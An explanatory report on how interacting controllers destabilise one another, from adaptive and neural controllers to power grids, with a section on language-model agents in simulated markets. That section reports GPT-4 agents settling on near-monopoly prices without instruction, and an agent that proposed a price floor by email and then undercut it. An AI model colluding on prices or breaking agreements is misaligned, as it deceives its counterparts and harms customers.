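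Even retraining on the same task with the same method can change the margin. Venkataraman and Seiler trained a controller for a simplified flexible aircraft 25 times, starting from new random settings each time. The scores, where lower is better, were fairly similar, from 0.0075 to 0.0085, but the increase in gain that the loop was guaranteed to tolerate ranged from 1.3% to 31%. An owner who compared only the old and new versions' scores could easily miss such a change.

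*Adaptive controllers* keep retuning their own gains during operation. Engineers built them long before they used deep neural networks, and by the end of the 1970s they had proved several designs stable. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues showed in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983) that these proofs relied on unrealistic knowledge of the controlled system, because real systems always have some fast behavior that the model leaves out and always face disturbances.

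In the simplest design, each gain changes at a rate proportional to the product of the error and a measured signal. If a disturbance makes the error and the signal oscillate together, that product has a nonzero average. For example, two sine waves of amplitude 0.1 that are in step have an average product of 0.005. If the gain changes by that much each second, it drifts by 5 in 1,000 seconds, even though the disturbance never grows. Rohrs and colleagues therefore describe the adaptation mechanism as having infinite gain, because a bounded oscillation can eventually produce an arbitrarily large change.

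In one of their simulations, the controller had to hold a constant output despite a small disturbance that repeated about every 0.8 seconds. The output seemed to settle into a steady swing, but one gain kept drifting and made the loop unstable within ten simulated minutes. Halving the disturbance makes the instability take about four times as long to appear. A small swing left over from a neighboring loop would be a disturbance of this kind, so a joint test lasting a few minutes could end long before the loop became unstable.

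Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. Part of the problem in that simulation was the constant target, which gives a controller too little information to determine two gains at once. Many combinations of gains hold the output at the target equally well, and a disturbance can push the gains from one combination to the next. Engineers can add a slow test signal or switch off adaptation when the data are uninformative. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues instead keep the adapted gains within fixed bounds. Their solution applies to linear systems whose full state the controller can measure, the same condition that gives optimal controllers their good margins.

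### Certifying a neural network

The quickest way to certify a neural controller is to use its Lipschitz constant as its gain in the small-gain theorem, which requires the product of the gains around the loop to be below 1.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) notes that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast for all large networks. Engineers therefore use upper bounds. The simplest is the product of the layers' largest possible gains, which can be far too high. For example, a layer of two ReLU units can compute the absolute value of a number. The result never changes by more than the input does, so the Lipschitz constant is 1, but multiplying the gains of the weights before and after the units gives 2. Ten such steps in a row still compute the absolute value, so the constant is still 1, but the bound grows to 1,024.

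A better bound uses the fact that each unit's slope lies between 0 and 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes a method, published by Fazlyab and colleagues in 2019, that expresses this fact as *quadratic constraints*, which are inequalities between squares and products of the signals. A *semidefinite program*, a type of optimization over matrices, then finds the smallest bound that follows from these constraints. For the single absolute-value step, this bound is the exact value, 1.

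The calculation requires a lot of computing power for large networks, so *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* breaks it into smaller parts. It also considers only a limited range of inputs, and if that range is small enough, its bound is close to the network's actual slope. This suits a controller that stays near one operating point, but the bound does not apply if a neighbor pushes the system out of that range.

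Even an exact Lipschitz constant may give an overly cautious result, because the small-gain theorem does not account for the direction of the response, as the two-server example showed. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) retains more detail by combining the constraints on every unit with the model of the controlled system in one semidefinite program.

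Their program looks for a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity like stored energy that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. If the program finds one, the system returns to its target from anywhere inside a certain region. Yin and colleagues restrict each unit's input to a fixed range, which allows tighter limits on its output. For inputs between −1 and 1, for instance, the output of the common tanh function is always between 76% and 100% of the input. The program must then confirm that the system never leaves the region where these limits apply.

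The method was tested in simulation on a pendulum with two state variables and on a car's steering with four. Both controllers were neural networks with two layers of 32 units, trained by reinforcement learning. The car's certificate also covers steering errors of up to 10%, with any timing, as long as a stable linear process produces them. It could cover a second controller that reacts only to the steering command and never adds more than a tenth of it, but not one that reads the car's position and steers on its own.

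For the car, the researchers also tried an extra constraint that links each unit's responses at successive moments. By their measure, this made the certified region about 3.4 times larger, although the car and controller were the same. The first certificate had therefore left out many starting points from which the car was safe, and the second may still leave out others.

Such programs grow with the total number of units. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, reduce the final stability test to a size that depends only on the last two layers. For a network with 50 layers of 100 units, the test would scale with 200 units instead of 5,000. The test keeps some of the detail that a pure small-gain test discards, and repeating the calculation can make it less conservative. It doesn't need a known resting point because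 it compares two possible histories of the same system and proves that they converge, which is useful when disturbances shift where the system settles.

Another approach trains a second neural network to serve as the Lyapunov function and uses a *verifier* to check it. The function has to fall everywhere in the region, so testing sample points would not be enough. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a leading verifier checks this. It calculates limits on the function's change that hold for every state in a box. If the limits are inconclusive, it splits the box and tries again, handling tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor.

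This approach can handle more kinds of network and system than most semidefinite programs, but the space to search grows quickly with the number of state variables. Dividing each variable's range into ten gives 100 boxes for two variables and a trillion for twelve. The verifier avoids most of that work by splitting only the boxes it has to, but twelve variables can still be too many. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports that even a search for counterexamples, which is easier than a proof, failed on its hardest system, which had 12 state variables. A fleet of servers or a regional grid has far more state variables than that.

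Verification is also difficult near the target, where the Lyapunov function decreases too little for the computed bounds to confirm the decrease. Researchers often exclude a small region there or allow a small tolerance, so the resulting certificate may permit a small, persistent oscillation. That oscillation could be enough to make a neighboring adaptive controller's gains drift.

All these methods need a model of everything else in the loop. When a neighbor changes, the certificate remains valid only if the change is within the uncertainty the engineer allowed for.

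### Learned voltage controllers with limited slopes

Engineers can restrict what a neural network is able to learn instead of certifying it after training. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) does this for a power grid with a separate neural controller at each connection point, or *bus*. Each controller's local policy must be *monotone*, meaning that a larger error always produces a larger correction, and its slope must stay below a limit.

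The simplest version gives every bus the same limit:

slope < 2 / λmax(X)

Here X is a table showing how far a correction at each bus moves the voltage at every bus. Its largest eigenvalue, λmax, is the factor by which corrections move the voltages when they follow the pattern in which they reinforce one another most. If every policy has a constant slope k, each round multiplies voltage errors in that pattern by 1 − kλmax, which is between −1 and 1 only if the slope is below the limit.

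This extends the rule for total gain to a whole network. For two identical controllers with a cross-effect of 0.8, λmax is 1.8 and the limit is 1.11, as in the earlier model. Adding a third controller with the same cross-effects raises λmax to 2.6 and lowers the limit to 0.77.

The 2021 paper calculates a separate limit for each bus, which gives the training more freedom. In simulations from random starting conditions, the resulting controllers had an average cost about 5.3% lower than learned controllers with one limit for all buses, and about 18.2% lower than the best linear controllers. The learned controllers with the shared limit therefore had a cost about 14% lower than the linear ones, so most of the reduction came from allowing a nonlinear response. Training without any stability limit could produce unstable controllers.

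Limits like these also solve much of the retraining problem. In the linear model of the network, any owner can replace a policy, even during operation, as long as the new one is monotone and within its limit. The neighbors don't have to retune or even know about the change. But somebody must calculate X for the whole network and recalculate it when the wiring changes or a new controller joins. The guarantee also fails if one maker ignores its limit.

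Similar conditions exist for controlling a grid's frequency. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) uses controllers that add up past errors and exchange information. The system stays stable with any policy whose output is zero at zero input, always increases with the input and is never infinitely steep, provided the costs at the buses meet one further assumption. These conditions set no numerical limit on the slope, but a real controller would still need one because of its delay.

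Requiring each policy to be monotone on its own can rule out combinations that would work well. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) allows controllers that can communicate to meet a less strict condition collectively. The controllers then depend on the communication links, so their owners would need to know what happens when a link fails.

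### Learning to calm a neighbor

A learned controller can also stabilize a system that fixed controllers would make unstable. In the two-server model, two fixed programs with gains of 1.2 are unstable together. If B's program learns while A's stays fixed, B's program settles on a gain of −0.2. It then pushes slightly in the wrong direction, which cancels A's overcorrection, and the imbalance disappears in one minute.

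This solution depends on A's program staying switched on. If company A takes it offline for maintenance, B's program makes the imbalance grow by 20% a minute. The pair lacks integrity, the property that Grosdidier studied, although it works perfectly while both programs are running. Requiring B's policy to be monotone would prevent this growth, because its gain could not fall below zero. But with A's gain at 1.2, B's best choice would then be to do almost nothing, and the imbalance would take a few minutes to disappear.

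The studies of learned controllers described here provide little direct evidence about how these controllers behave alongside unfamiliar ones. Venkataraman and Seiler tested one controller at a time, as did Yin and colleagues, and the 2021 voltage paper trained all its controllers under the same kind of limit. A more demanding test would pair a learned controller with neighbors that were not part of its training and vary the neighbors' gains and delays. It would also switch off each neighbor in turn, because the learned controller may have come to depend on it.

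## What have experiments with interacting language-model agents shown?

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It becomes an agent when a program repeatedly sends it instructions and new measurements, together called the *prompt*, and carries out its replies. Such an agent can act as a controller, for example by using each day's sales figures to set a shop's price for the next day.

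This controller's gain, or how strongly it responds to a rival's price cut, depends on the wording of its instructions, on what has happened so far and partly on chance, so engineers can't read it from a setting. Its delay also varies, because some models write out long reasoning before they answer, and some owners consult the model only occasionally to save money. If the owner rents the model over the internet, its maker may replace it without notice, which can change the gain as retraining does.

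### How wording changes the gain

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Each agent saw both agents' prices from the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The agents could not message each other. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

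The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions. In one version they repeated that profit was the goal, and in the other they noted that a lower price usually sells more units. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, and the first led to profits close to a monopolist's.

The wording also changed how strongly the agents reacted to each other. When a rival's price rose by $1, an agent's next price rose by about 10 cents on average under the first version and 2 cents under the second. Agents also carried over part of any gap between their own last price and its usual level, at 48 cents per dollar under the first version and 28 cents under the second. At these rates, if both prices start $1 above their usual levels, the gap after four periods is about 12 cents under the first version and less than 1 cent under the second, so it shrinks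 toward zero in both cases. But these averages explain only 21% and 8% of the variation in prices, so agents could still have reacted strongly on occasion.

An agent's notes to itself are also part of the feedback loop. Fish and colleagues restarted runs partway through and replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. That agent's next price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by about as much.

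Owners may find such effects hard to predict. In another test, the researchers told the agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make future retaliation less of a threat. The average price hardly changed, and the agents wrote about price wars more often. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with the newer model GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions. Prices averaged 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

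### Prices that settle, cycle or climb

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market, where all customers buy from the cheapest seller and sellers with equal prices split the customers. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The competitive price was at most about 0.13, and the maximum was 0.36.

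They compared two main designs. A "history agent" reads the full list of recent prices, including its rivals', and sets a new price every period. A "summary agent" reads a summary of its own results and gives a probability for each price on a list. The program then draws prices using those probabilities. The agent usually sets the probabilities only every 25 or 50 periods, but in the mixed markets below it did so every period.

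| Sellers | Runs | What prices did |
|---|---|---|
| Two history agents | 5 | stayed high |
| Two summary agents | 10 for each interval | fell quickly to the competitive level and stayed there |
| History agent and a simple fixed rule | 1 | climbed to the maximum by period 21 and stayed there |
| History agent and summary agent, both seeing rival prices | 1 | settled near the maximum after about 45 periods |
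| The same pair, with the rival's price hidden from the summary agent | 1 | kept cycling, with an average of 0.26 |
| Three history agents | 1 | repeatedly fell and jumped back up |
| Four history agents | 1 | reached the maximum in period 74 and stayed there |

The runs with two summary agents lasted 2,000 periods, and those with only history agents or a mixed pair lasted 300. Customers kept 95% of the gains from trade when two summary agents competed, but only 15% with two history agents.

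The climb in the third row is a small runaway. The fixed rule raised its price by one step after any sale and lowered it by one step after a period without sales. Against a rival with a constant price, it would hover around that price. But from period 3 the history agent charged the same price as the rule, so the two shared the customers. The rule's share counted as a sale, so it raised its price, and the agent followed. The climb stopped only when both reached the maximum price. Their prices rose by equal steps, whereas the booksellers' prices had risen by a growing amount each round.

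Hiding information can weaken the coupling between agents without removing it. Bichler and colleagues found that, in a less harsh market, hiding the rival's price from two history agents, or summarizing the price history for them, roughly halved how far prices rose above the competitive level. In the mixed pair, the summary agent could still infer from its own sales when its rival's price was high. Hiding that price lowered the average price but made prices cycle instead of staying steady.

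The last five rows of the table each describe a single run, so they show what can happen but not how often. They don't show, for example, that adding a fourth seller makes prices steadier.

### Simulated stock markets

Bubbles give agents more room to amplify one another. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, put six agents in a simulated market for 50 periods and tested 15 models. The agents forecast the price of a share and earned more for accurate forecasts. The higher their average forecast, the higher the actual price:

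price = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the share's average dividend, and the 1.05 reflects a 5% interest rate. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also the value of the future dividends. Agents had to make each forecast before seeing the current price, so they worked from data one period old.

The loop's stability depends on how the agents forecast. If they all expect the last known price to continue, any deviation of the price from 60 shrinks by about 5% a period. If they all extend the latest trend in a straight line, the deviation can grow by as much as 80% a period. A cap of 1,000 on each agent's forecast limited the growth.

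Four models, including OpenAI's o3 and the smaller Qwen3-14B from Alibaba, produced a bubble in every run when all six agents used the same model. The researchers counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. A fifth model, Qwen3-32B, produced bubbles in 40% of runs, and the other ten never did. Three of those ten, GPT-5 Mini and two Gemini models, kept the price at or very near 60. Human participants in the original experiment produced bubbles in five of six markets.

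Qwen3-14B always formed bubbles with its reasoning mode on and never with it off. An owner or maker who switched that mode on to get better answers could therefore make a calm market unstable.

Saxena and colleagues write that an earlier paper, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), found older models less prone to bubbles than people. They suggest such results may reflect how few kinds of agent the experiments included.

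### Agents that share a model

Agents that use the same model may react alike, so their gains add up, as they do for identical controllers correcting the same error. In the simulated stock market, each agent contributes a sixth of the average forecast. Suppose some agents extend the latest trend in a straight line while the rest always forecast 60:

| Trend-following agents out of six | Change in the size of a swing each period |
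|---|---|
| 2 | shrinks by 20% |
| 3 | shrinks by 2% |
| 4 | grows by 13% |

The market is barely stable with three trend followers and becomes unstable with a fourth. If several traders choose the same popular model, they could exceed that limit of three without knowing about one another. In nearly all of the experiments, agents with the same model gave different forecasts, but for 14 of the 15 models the forecasts were similar enough that all of a model's runs had the same outcome, either a bubble or no bubble.

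Mixing models did not reliably prevent bubbles. Saxena and colleagues combined six different models, only two of which formed bubbles by themselves. About half of the 50 runs still produced a bubble, and in 12% of runs it came only after 25 fairly calm periods. By the simple calculation above, two trend followers would not have been enough to cause a bubble, so some of the other agents must have changed their behavior. The researchers reach the same conclusion because prices rose higher than they could have if the two calmest models had kept forecasting 60.

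*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) makes the common suggestion of using a greater variety of models to reduce the risk of many agents failing together. In this market, a mix of models did better than six agents that all formed bubbles but worse than six calm ones. Mixing models also made the outcome much harder to predict from tests of each model alone.

### Do general-purpose agents worsen feedback loops or damp them?

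Hammond and colleagues list destabilizing dynamics among the main risk factors when advanced AI agents interact. They argue that agents that adapt their strategies to one another create more opportunities for feedback loops, cycles and chaos than a single fixed program does. Competition also favors fast agents, which leaves people less time to step in. If a few models control a vast number of agents, many of those agents may act on the same signal at once.

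They acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simple learning programs in small, abstract games, and that they knew of no chaos in leading AI systems. They cite few examples with large models. In one, a 2023 demonstration, Fort connected the image-reading version of GPT-4 in a loop with the image generator DALL-E 3. The outputs stayed stable for some starting inputs but not for others.

The opposing argument is that a general-purpose agent, unlike a thermostat, might recognize that it is caught in a loop, tell the other agents and agree with them to stop. A repricing program with this ability could have noticed that $2 million was an absurd price for a biology book.

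The experiments offer some support for the first part of this argument, that agents can notice a loop. When Saxena and colleagues put one Gemini-3-Flash agent among five Qwen3-14B agents, it worked out how the others were forecasting. It sometimes referred to the market's price formula, which it had not been given and had probably learned in training. But its instructions rewarded accurate forecasts, so it used this knowledge to follow the bubble. It earned more than the Qwen agents and made the bubbles sharper. On average, prices took 5.9 periods to fall by half after the peak, compared with 8.6 when all six agents used Qwen3-14B.

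A GPT-5 Mini agent in the same position made the bubbles gentler. They took 9.2 periods to peak, compared with 6.6 with six Qwen agents. It earned much less than the Gemini agent, apparently because it was slower to give up its estimate of the share's real value. An owner choosing between the two by earnings would pick the Gemini agent, which made the market less stable.

Evidence about communication is more limited. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, in which one agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a competitive version in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. The drinks cost them $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below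 $2.15. After the others agreed, GPT-5.6 Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to Reece (2026), who summarizes a TechCrunch report.

These are second-hand accounts of one simulation, but they point to two weaknesses in the argument. An agent may break an agreement if doing so is profitable, and an agreement that ends a price war may be a cartel. The GPT-4 agents that expressed more concern about price wars also charged higher prices.

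A fairer test would use a loop that harms all the agents' owners, such as the flapping of a shared server fleet, and let the agents warn one another. Neither Fish and colleagues nor Saxena and colleagues gave their agents a way to do this. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulated market where agents for customers and businesses can search, negotiate and trade, could be adapted for such a test. Its experiments measure how well the market serves its users and how easily agents can be manipulated, not whether swings grow.

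Even agents that cooperate perfectly need time to exchange messages. Exchanging them may be practical when prices change once a day, but probably not when trades take place within seconds, as in the Flash Crash.

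## How is an oscillation traced to the loops that cause it?

In a chemical plant, one cycling control loop can make dozens of measurements swing with the same period. If twenty loops are swinging, a fault in one may be driving the other nineteen. Thornhill and Horch (2006), in *Advances and new directions in plant-wide controller performance assessment*, explain that disturbances spread easily in modern plants because they recycle material, reuse heat and have few large tanks to absorb variations.

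An oscillation may come from a sticking valve, a faulty sensor, a badly tuned controller, a disturbance from outside the plant, or an interaction between loops that work well separately. Testing every loop in turn takes a long time, so engineers first narrow the search with data recorded during normal operation.

### Finding and grouping the swings

A plant may record thousands of signals, too many to inspect by eye. The *autocorrelation function* compares a signal with a copy of itself shifted in time. If a signal repeats every 40 samples, it matches the copy best at shifts of 40, 80 and so on, and is opposite to it at 20 and 60. Random noise matches itself only when there is no shift, so it mostly drops out at other shifts.

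Thornhill, Huang and Zhang (2003), in *Detection of multiple oscillations in control loops*, look for swings by checking how regularly this function crosses zero. Their index is

r = mean interval between crossings / (3 × standard deviation of the intervals)

and a value above 1 indicates an oscillation. If the intervals average 20 samples with a standard deviation of 1, r is 20/3, or about 6.7. The function crosses zero twice per cycle, so the period is 40 samples. Filtering the data first lets the method find several oscillations in one signal.

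*A method for detecting non-stationary oscillations in process plants* (Tikkala, Zakharov and Jämsä-Jounela, 2014) explains that the threshold follows from how noise behaves. When a signal doesn't oscillate, the standard deviation of the intervals is about equal to their mean, so r is about one-third. For r to exceed 1, the mean must be more than three times the standard deviation.

A slow drift can hide an oscillation from the autocorrelation method, which found none in a benchmark signal with a rising trend. Tikkala and colleagues' method, which removes the drift first, detected the oscillation with an index of 3.03. But it missed a clear oscillation in a noisier signal, where the index was only 0.58.

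Power-grid monitors usually measure a signal's energy within preset frequency bands. Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues (2026) warn in *Optimally Setting RMS Energy Bands for Detecting Oscillations* that the traditional bands can perform poorly on modern grids, where local dynamics are fast and largely unknown.

The next step is to group signals that share an oscillation. A signal's *power spectrum* shows how much of its variation occurs at each frequency. In *PSCMAP* (Tangirala, Shah and Thornhill, 2005), the similarity of two spectra ranges from 0 to 1:

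similarity = Σ(P₁ × P₂) / √(ΣP₁² × ΣP₂²)

P₁ and P₂ are the two signals' power at each frequency. For example, a signal with 90% of its power at a slow frequency and 10% at a fast one has a similarity of 0.99 to a signal with an 80–20 split and 0.22 to one with a 10–90 split.

Tangirala and colleagues applied this comparison to a simulated pulp mill with 12 loops. Nine loops shared one oscillation, two shared another, and the last showed only noise. Because the comparison ignores timing, it can match loops that peak at different moments, but it can't show where the oscillation started.

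### Sticking valves and other nonlinear faults

A valve with too much friction doesn't move when its controller first changes the command. The command keeps changing until the valve breaks free and jumps too far, and the controller then pushes it back. The resulting swing is regular but contains *harmonics*, weaker swings at multiples of the main frequency, so it isn't a smooth sine wave.

Engineers can test for such a source by making artificial copies of a signal with the same power spectrum but random phases. If the original differs clearly from the copies, for example by being easier to predict, something nonlinear probably produced it. The signal with the strongest nonlinearity is usually nearest the source, because tanks and pipes smooth out the harmonics as the oscillation travels. Thornhill and Horch say this works very well in practice, although nobody has fully explained it in theory.

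In one reported case, five controllers at a refinery were oscillating. Grouping the signals revealed two separate oscillations with similar periods, about 6.9 and 6.3 minutes. The slower one affected a steam-flow controller, a temperature controller and a gas analyzer's controller. Nonlinearity tests pointed to the steam-flow loop, which had a faulty sensor. Water repeatedly collected beside the sensor's measuring plate until there was enough to siphon through.

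The faster oscillation affected two pressure controllers and showed no nonlinearity. Thornhill and Horch suspected that the controllers were interacting, because changing one controller's set point made both pressures swing.

The steam sensor also produced nonlinearity, so nonlinearity alone doesn't prove that a valve is at fault. If the plant measures the flow through a valve, an engineer can plot it against the controller's command, which gives a straight line for a healthy linear valve. Changing the controller's gain is another good test, because it changes the size and period of an oscillation caused by a sticking valve.

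### Ranking the possible sources

Analysts can use several methods to look for the source by testing which signals help predict others. In a test of *Granger causality*, an analyst forecasts signal B from its own past, then adds the past of signal A. If the forecast improves, A may be influencing B. *Transfer entropy* measures how much A's past reduces the uncertainty about B's next value, without assuming a linear relationship.

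These comparisons produce a map of arrows between signals. *Plant-wide fault and disturbance screening using combined transfer entropy and eigenvector centrality* (2019) ranks the signals on such a map by giving each signal a score that depends on the scores of the signals it is linked to.

Prediction can suggest a cause where there is none. Suppose a change in cooling-water temperature reaches a reactor after one minute and a distillation column after three. The reactor's temperature then helps predict the column's, even if the reactor has no effect on the column.

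A perfectly regular oscillation is also hard to trace. Two past values of a sine wave are enough to predict the next one exactly, so no other signal can improve the forecast. The timing of the peaks doesn't show which signal leads, because in a seven-minute cycle, a signal that peaks one minute before another also peaks six minutes after it. The methods therefore depend on irregularities that travel from one signal to the next.

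The plant's layout can rule out some false causal links. Thornhill and Horch describe a prototype program, developed by University College London and the engineering company ABB, that reads an electronic drawing of the plant. The program checks whether pipes or control signals connect a suspected source to every place where the oscillation appears. If two candidates remain, it favors the one farther upstream.

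### Why interaction is the hardest diagnosis

When two loops destabilize each other, each loop's past behavior helps predict the other's future behavior, so the arrows in a causal graph run both ways and show no single starting point. Testing the loops separately doesn't reveal the cause either, because each valve, sensor and controller may be working properly.

In 2006, Thornhill and Horch listed detecting controller interactions from routine data as an open problem, though they reported some progress in a study with the oil company BP. No signal in the process was nonlinear, but the transfer-entropy map showed all the variables around a recycle stream in the order of flow. This suggested that the recycle caused the oscillation, rather than any one controller.

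The shape of a swing offers another clue. Control Global's *Interactions Recommendations Tips* (2014) links three patterns to the relative gain, the measure of interaction called λ earlier:

| What the loop does | Likely relative gain |
|---|---|
| Swings are larger and slower, but the loop returns to its set point at a normal rate | between 0 and 1 |
| The period hardly changes, but the return is very slow | above 1 |
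| Swings are severe and close to instability | negative |

These patterns are only a guide, since bad tuning can also produce large or slow swings in a loop that has no neighbors.

### Opening one loop at a time

The decisive test is to open one loop at a time and watch whether the oscillation dies out. An engineer *opens* a loop by switching its controller to manual, which holds the controller's output constant, and closes that loop again before opening the next one.

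| The swing stops when the engineer opens | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| only loop A | a fault in loop A |
| only loop B | a fault in loop B |
| either loop | interaction between A and B |
| neither loop | another loop or an outside disturbance |

The control consultant Michael Brown describes a typical interaction on instrumentation.co.za. At a mine's processing plant, one controller held the flow of a fluid while another held its pressure by sending some of the fluid back. Flow and pressure both swung by about 10% every 100 seconds, which upset many processes downstream. Brown notes that operators soon learn they can stop the cycling by switching one of two interacting loops to manual control. He fixed the problem by making the pressure loop respond about three times more slowly.

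During the test, nothing automatically corrects the flow or temperature that the open loop normally controls. The test can also take hours. If a swing shrinks by 10% per cycle after the loop is opened, it takes 22 cycles to fall to a tenth of its size, or about two and a half hours for a seven-minute cycle. According to *Detection and Diagnosis of Oscillation in Control Loops*, a 1997 paper by Thornhill and Hägglund, a full diagnosis typically requires a special test with the loop out of routine operation. The paper uses patterns in the routine data to recommend which test to try.

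It is a mistake to stop testing once switching off one controller ends the oscillation, because the oscillation may depend on other controllers too. In Ford's cloud example, company A could switch off its load balancer, see the swing stop and conclude that its own program was faulty. Company B could reach the same conclusion about its program.

Opening one loop at a time can also miss an interaction between several controllers. In the earlier model with one minute of extra delay, the total gain has to stay below 1 for a swing to die out. Four controllers with gains of 0.5 each have a total gain of 2, and switching off any one of them leaves 1.5. The swing therefore keeps growing in every test, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that none of the four is involved.

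A loop may already be open without anyone noticing. According to Control Global, a controller whose output has reached its limit is effectively open, so switching it to manual changes nothing. The engineer should also watch more than one measurement, because if loop B is only passing on an oscillation from loop A, opening B may calm everything downstream while the fault in A continues.

### The Florida power plant of January 11, 2019

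Finding the source can be difficult even when only one controller is faulty. On January 11, 2019, a steam turbine in Florida caused an oscillation across the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that serves the eastern United States and much of Canada. NERC's *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019) traces the oscillation to a failed connection in the equipment that measured the generator's voltage.

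Because of the bad reading, the turbine's controls calculated that the generator was producing much less power than the steam supplied. Such an imbalance could make a turbine spin too fast, so the controls shut its intercept valves. Output fell, the apparent imbalance disappeared, and a timer let the valves reopen. The reading was still wrong, so the cycle repeated about every four seconds.

The plant's output swung by about 200 megawatts, at almost the same frequency as a natural oscillation of the grid. Florida was well placed to excite that oscillation, and power swings of about 50 megawatts appeared as far away as New England. The natural oscillation was well damped, which limited the danger.

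Grid operators noticed the swing quickly but couldn't tell where it came from. Most of their tools failed to locate the source. Their shared hotline was out of order, so they called one another individually, and some of the information they passed on was wrong. Some generators were taken off automatic control to try to stop the swing, and several operators were considering shutting down larger ones.

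Staff at the Florida plant saw the valves opening and closing but could not see the alarm that would have explained it. After 18 minutes, they shut down the turbine and the oscillation died out. Operators elsewhere did not confirm the source until several hours later.

Another possible cause in the recordings was a generator far from Florida that kept swinging for about ten seconds after the turbine shut down. NERC attributes the continued swinging to badly tuned voltage controls there. NERC could not explain why the swing grew in parts of the grid while the turbine's own swing stayed the same size. At one location, the voltage swing doubled from about 4 to 8 kilovolts.

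### Following the energy

The Florida event was a *forced oscillation*, meaning that a persistent periodic disturbance drove it. *Feasibility of Pareto-Improving Damping Control of Forced Oscillations* (2026) says that finding and disconnecting the source is widely regarded as the most effective cure. Engineers can look for the source with the *dissipating energy flow* method, which uses measurements to estimate which equipment is adding energy to the oscillation. NERC's account does not mention anyone using this method during the event.

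For each device, an engineer calculates

W = ∫ P dθ + ∫ (Q/V) dV

where P and Q are the real and reactive power the device sends into the grid, and θ and V are the angle and size of the voltage at its terminals. The engineer first filters the data so that only the swing remains. If W rises from cycle to cycle, the device is a source of the oscillation. If W falls, the device is absorbing it.

The real-power part is simple to interpret because θ rises while the local frequency is above average. A generator that reduces its output at those moments absorbs energy and damps the swing, while one that increases its output adds energy to the swing. Tracing this energy identifies a source better than looking for the largest swing, which may be far from the source if the grid is resonating.

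According to *Identifiability Limits of Forced Oscillation Sources in Power Systems* (Sun, 2026), the method has worked well in many events caused by power plants but may fail when the oscillation is mainly in voltage and reactive power. In a simulation reported in *A Data-Driven Forced Oscillation Locating Method for Power Systems with Inverter-Based Resources* (2025), the method identified the wrong connection point, while the paper's own method found the right one.

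The results are less clear when controllers interact. In *Identification of Sub/Super-Synchronous Control Interaction Paths Using Dissipative Energy Flow*, Chatterjee, Nekkalapu and colleagues (2025) simulated a wind farm and a conventional generator connected to a larger grid. At first, both fed an oscillation at 25 Hz. When the researchers mistuned one of the wind farm's controllers, a second oscillation appeared at 105 Hz. The wind farm was its only source, and the conventional generator absorbed it while still feeding the one at 25 Hz.

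No single device is therefore to blame for the 25 Hz oscillation. The energy flow shows which devices are feeding it, and retuning one of them may be enough to stop it, but that doesn't mean the device's design was faulty.

Sun's paper examines a more basic limit. When a fault's strength is unknown, only the relative size and timing of the swings it causes at the available sensors can identify it. Suppose two power plants share one connection to the grid and all the sensors are beyond that connection. If a fault in either plant would produce swings with the same relative size and timing, no calculation based on a steady swing at one frequency can show which plant has the fault.

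A sensor between the plants might solve this, but identifying the plant still doesn't identify the faulty part inside it. Sun also lists cases where a method fails even though the patterns differ. The patterns may be too similar to distinguish given the errors in the model, the method may discard the information that separates them, or the method's physical assumptions may not fit the fault.

### Cloud systems and markets

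Tests for regular swings and shared spectra need only time series, so they work on server loads and prices too. Thornhill and Horch expected the techniques to transfer to supply chains and power grids once analysts adjusted the time scales. But supply-chain records are often weekly averages, so a year of data has only 52 points and would cover six or seven cycles of an eight-week swing in orders.

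Nonlinearity is a much weaker clue in software. Healthy autoscalers and repricing programs often have thresholds, minimums and sudden resets, so a nonlinear signal doesn't identify a faulty controller. The energy-flow method doesn't transfer directly, because server requests and prices have no equivalent of the energy exchanged at a generator's terminals.

Causal rankings could work if somebody collected all the records. Thornhill and Horch note that even on a power grid, generating companies own the generator speed measurements, while the transmission company owns the voltage and current measurements. IEEE Electrification (2021) says the data existed for the Florida event, but operators needed better sharing, grid-wide tools and joint procedures.

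Programs with different owners may also timestamp their logs using different clocks. If one program reacts to another within a second but their clocks differ by two seconds, the reaction can appear to come first. Minute-by-minute averages could hide the order altogether.

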